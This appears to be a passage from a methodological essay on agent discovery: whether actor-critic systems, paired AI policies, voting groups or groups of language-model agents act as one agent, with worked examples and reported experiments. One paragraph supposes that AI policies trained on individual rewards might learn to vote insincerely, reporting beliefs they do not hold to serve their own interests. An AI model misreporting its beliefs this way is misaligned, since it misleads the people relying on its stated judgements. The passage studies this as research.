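The procedure finds two agents in the actor-critic system. A terminal edge links the actor to the critic's rating of the chosen action, and another links the critic to its prediction error. Neither agent's utility is the reward itself, although the system as a whole seems to pursue it. Kenton and colleagues suggest a coarser graph that leaves out the critic, its ratings and its errors, and has a single agent that chooses actions to maximise reward.

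For example, suppose the system can press a button or wait. Pressing leads to a good state with probability 0.6, and waiting does so with probability 0.3. The chance of a reward is 0.8 in the good state and 0.2 otherwise. An accurate critic rates pressing at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56 and waiting at 0.38, so the actor presses. If the experimenter swaps the 0.6 and the 0.3 and the critic learns the new probabilities, the ratings swap and the actor waits. A single agent choosing actions to get the reward would do the same.

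Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this match holds for all such probabilities. They count a coarse model as valid if and only if it gives the same set of possible outcomes as the detailed model after every change that the coarse model covers. The coarse actor-critic model doesn't cover freezing the critic. With a frozen critic, the actor would go on pressing, so the system counts as one agent only while the critic keeps learning.

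The coarser graph can matter for safety. Kenton and colleagues discuss a mistaken model of the system in which only the critic counts as an agent. An analyst who relied on that model would conclude that the system has no incentive to influence the state of the world, but the single-agent graph correctly shows that it does.

The simultaneous two-route game fails the criterion of Jørgensen and colleagues. At *a* = 1, leaving out randomisation, the detailed model has two solutions, but a model with one planner has only the solution where both policies take B. The result would be different if each policy chose the route that would be best after its partner responded to it, which Jørgensen and colleagues call first-mover rationality. Both policies would then take B at *a* = 1 and A at *a* = 3, as a planner would. At *a* = 2, they would also have to break the tie in the same way, or one might take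 A and the other B.

### The assistance game

The terminal-edge procedure fails in an assistance game, where a robot helps a human whose preferences it can't observe. The human and the robot each make two decisions and share one utility. Terminal edges connect this utility to all four decisions, so the procedure treats the human and the robot as a single agent, which Kenton and colleagues regard as an error.

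They suggest that sufficient recall, which requires that an agent's own decision rules form no cycle, might help to separate agents that share a utility. Suppose a human points left or right to ask a robot for tea or coffee. The robot needs to know the human's rule to interpret the gesture, and the human needs to know the robot's rule to choose one. These two rules form a cycle, so the human and robot lack sufficient recall if they are treated as a single agent. That agent would know its preferences when pointing but have forgotten them when making the drink. Treated separately, the human and the robot each have sufficient recall if they remember what they have seen and done.

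This criterion would also separate the policies in the simultaneous two-route game with a shared payment. But it would wrongly split a single agent with a poor memory, such as Bob, who forgot his first entry in matching pennies. And it would not separate the two policies if policy 2 saw policy 1's route, because their rules would no longer form a cycle.

### Dependence on the chosen variables

As with the thermometer and its blueprint, the procedure's results depend on which variables the tester includes. If the cheese is missing from the mouse's graph, the procedure classifies the mouse's position as its utility. If a decision is missing, the procedure classifies the variables that decision directly affects as decisions. Jørgensen and colleagues avoid choosing between one utility variable and two by treating a utility as a function of what happens. For example, two agents may both care about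 the number of bicycles in the world, with one wanting more and the other fewer.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a measurement shows only how well a formal model fits a system. The actor-critic case partly supports this, since "two agents" and "one agent" are each accurate at a different level of detail. But some descriptions are still better than others. Once the tester has chosen the variables, a one-planner model predicts that the pair will move to B when *a* falls to 1, and this prediction can be wrong.

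### Group agency in philosophy

In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some committees, courts and companies are agents. They follow Daniel Dennett's view that a system is an agent if we can reliably predict it by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and acts on them rationally. We can interpret a group this way only if its beliefs are consistent, and majority voting doesn't guarantee that they will be.

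Moen (2021), in *Eliminating Group Agency*, illustrates the problem with three members voting on three connected propositions. Here they are three AI policies deciding whether to leave route A:

| | The payment for A has fallen | If it has fallen, we should move to B | We should move to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Policy 2 | yes | no | no |
| Policy 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

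Each policy is consistent, but a majority accepts each premise and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting procedure, majority voting included, can meet all four of these conditions: it accepts any consistent opinions from the members, always produces complete and consistent group judgements, gives every member equal weight, and settles each proposition in the same way, using only the votes on that proposition.

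List and Pettit prefer to give up the last condition. For example, the group could vote on the premises and deduce the conclusion. It would then move to B although two of its three members oppose the move. A group can even adopt a conclusion that every member rejects. Suppose a conclusion requires three premises, and each of three members rejects a different one. Every premise passes by two votes to one, so the group accepts the conclusion. If the same members voted directly on the conclusion, they would reject it. List and Pettit infer that a group's attitudes can't be reduced to those of its members, and that we need to treat some groups as agents to explain what they do.

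Moen replies that this argument assumes members vote sincerely. Suppose policy 2 cares most about staying on A and knows that the group will deduce its conclusion from the premises. It can vote that the payment has not fallen, even though it believes the payment has. The first premise then fails by two votes to one, and the group stays on A. The group has adopted a belief that most of its members think is false. This makes little sense if the group is a rational agent, but policy 2's preferences easily explain it. Moen therefore thinks we explain groups better by looking at their members.

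A tester could look for strategic voting by keeping the members' evidence the same and changing what each member gains from the group's decision. If the group's stated belief about the payment changes, its members are probably voting to serve their own interests. AI policies trained on individual rewards might well learn to vote this way.

*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* tests the voting problem empirically and finds no gap between groups' attitudes and their members' attitudes. It concludes that the problem matters for designing institutions but that it doesn't show that groups have minds. Even a group with perfectly consistent beliefs might not change its behaviour when the effects of its actions change, so checking for consistency can't replace the mechanism-change test.

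### Recent tests on groups

Jørgensen and colleagues tested how well a one-agent model predicts groups that vote. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their country should pollute. Citizens benefited from their own country's pollution up to a point and suffered from the world total. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences and trained a neural network to translate each change into preferences for whole countries. They then compared the model's predictions for 500 new changes with a baseline that assumed no change in pollution:

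| Voting method | Error of one-agent model | Error of baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 |

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves method uses payments to give the country's citizens a reason to report their preferences honestly, then picks the pollution level with the highest total utility for them. In this simulation, the researchers knew in advance that a one-agent model would fit the method's choices exactly. The result for the median vote is more informative because the model reduced the error by 89% without such a guarantee.

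Under the random dictator method, each country acts exactly on the preferences of one citizen chosen by lot, so after each draw it has one objective. The model fails because it has to make a single prediction for many different dictators. This is much like averaging over runs that settled on different routes.

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, studied groups of ten language-model agents. Each agent guessed a number, and the guesses had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't communicate and learnt only whether the total was too high or too low. Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions and measured how well the guesses of three agents together predicted the group's next error. The result was close to zero when the agents had only the instructions, or the instructions and a persona, but clearly positive when they had a persona and a prompt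 to think about what the others might do. Success rates did not differ significantly between the conditions.

Riedl concludes that prompts can turn a collection of agents into an integrated group, but some of the evidence is weak for individual groups. On another measure of whether the whole predicts more than its parts, results were significant at the 5% level for only about 3.5% of groups, no more than chance would produce, although the pooled result was highly significant.

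These measures also test something other than agency. Two policies that always take A would score zero even if one planner controlled both, because constant behaviour carries no information. A tester could run a mechanism-change test on Riedl's groups by rewarding them for missing the target and checking whether they learn to miss it.

*Superminds Test* (2026) examines collective intelligence, which it defines as a group doing better than its best member could alone. Collective intelligence is also different from agency, because the average of many independent guesses may be more accurate than any single guess even if none of the guessers would respond to a change in what the average is used for.

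*How to Count AIs* (2026) asks whether seventeen instances of the language model Claude are one agent or seventeen, and proposes counting coherent bundles of beliefs and desires. In a mechanism-change test, the answer could depend on how the instances learn of the change, because retraining their shared weights could change how all seventeen behave, while a message to one instance changes only that instance's behavior.

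### Reaching a verdict

Before the test, the tester should fix the variables, the changes to make and the objective that the group supposedly serves. If the tester infers the objective from the group's behaviour, they should use some changes to infer it and others to check it. Otherwise, they can always find an objective that fits the behaviour. If neither the group nor its members respond to a large enough change that they had time to learn about, the test has found no agent.

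The tester should call the group one agent only if the objective predicts the group's joint response to every change, from every starting point. If possible, the changes should include one after which the group could stay as it was if each member chose its best response separately. In the simultaneous two-route game, the pair should move from A to B when *a* falls to 1 and back to A when it returns to 3, while unchanged controls stay put. Two policies that only played best responses to each other would have no reason to make either move. Even if the group is one agent, its members may also be agents, as in the actor-critic system. If the members can communicate, the tester should repeat the test with communication blocked, because the group may act as one agent only while they can talk.

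To classify a group as "several agents", the tester needs evidence about its members as well as the group. When their partners follow a script, at least two members should respond to changes in their own payments and ignore changes that affect only their partners' payments. The group's responses should also be inconsistent with the proposed objective. If that objective is to maximize the joint payment, a pair meets this condition by staying on A at *a* = 1, where the objective predicts B, but leaving A at *a* = −1, which shows that the pair was able to adapt.

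In other cases, the verdict is "undetermined". If a pair moves to B at *a* = −1 and the tester has tried no other change, one planner and two separate policies explain the move equally well. Testing *a* = 1 may distinguish them, but not if the pair stays on A and a gradient method trained both policies on one shared reward, because one program and two separate learners would make the same updates. The tester should then report how the training works and leave the number of agents undetermined.
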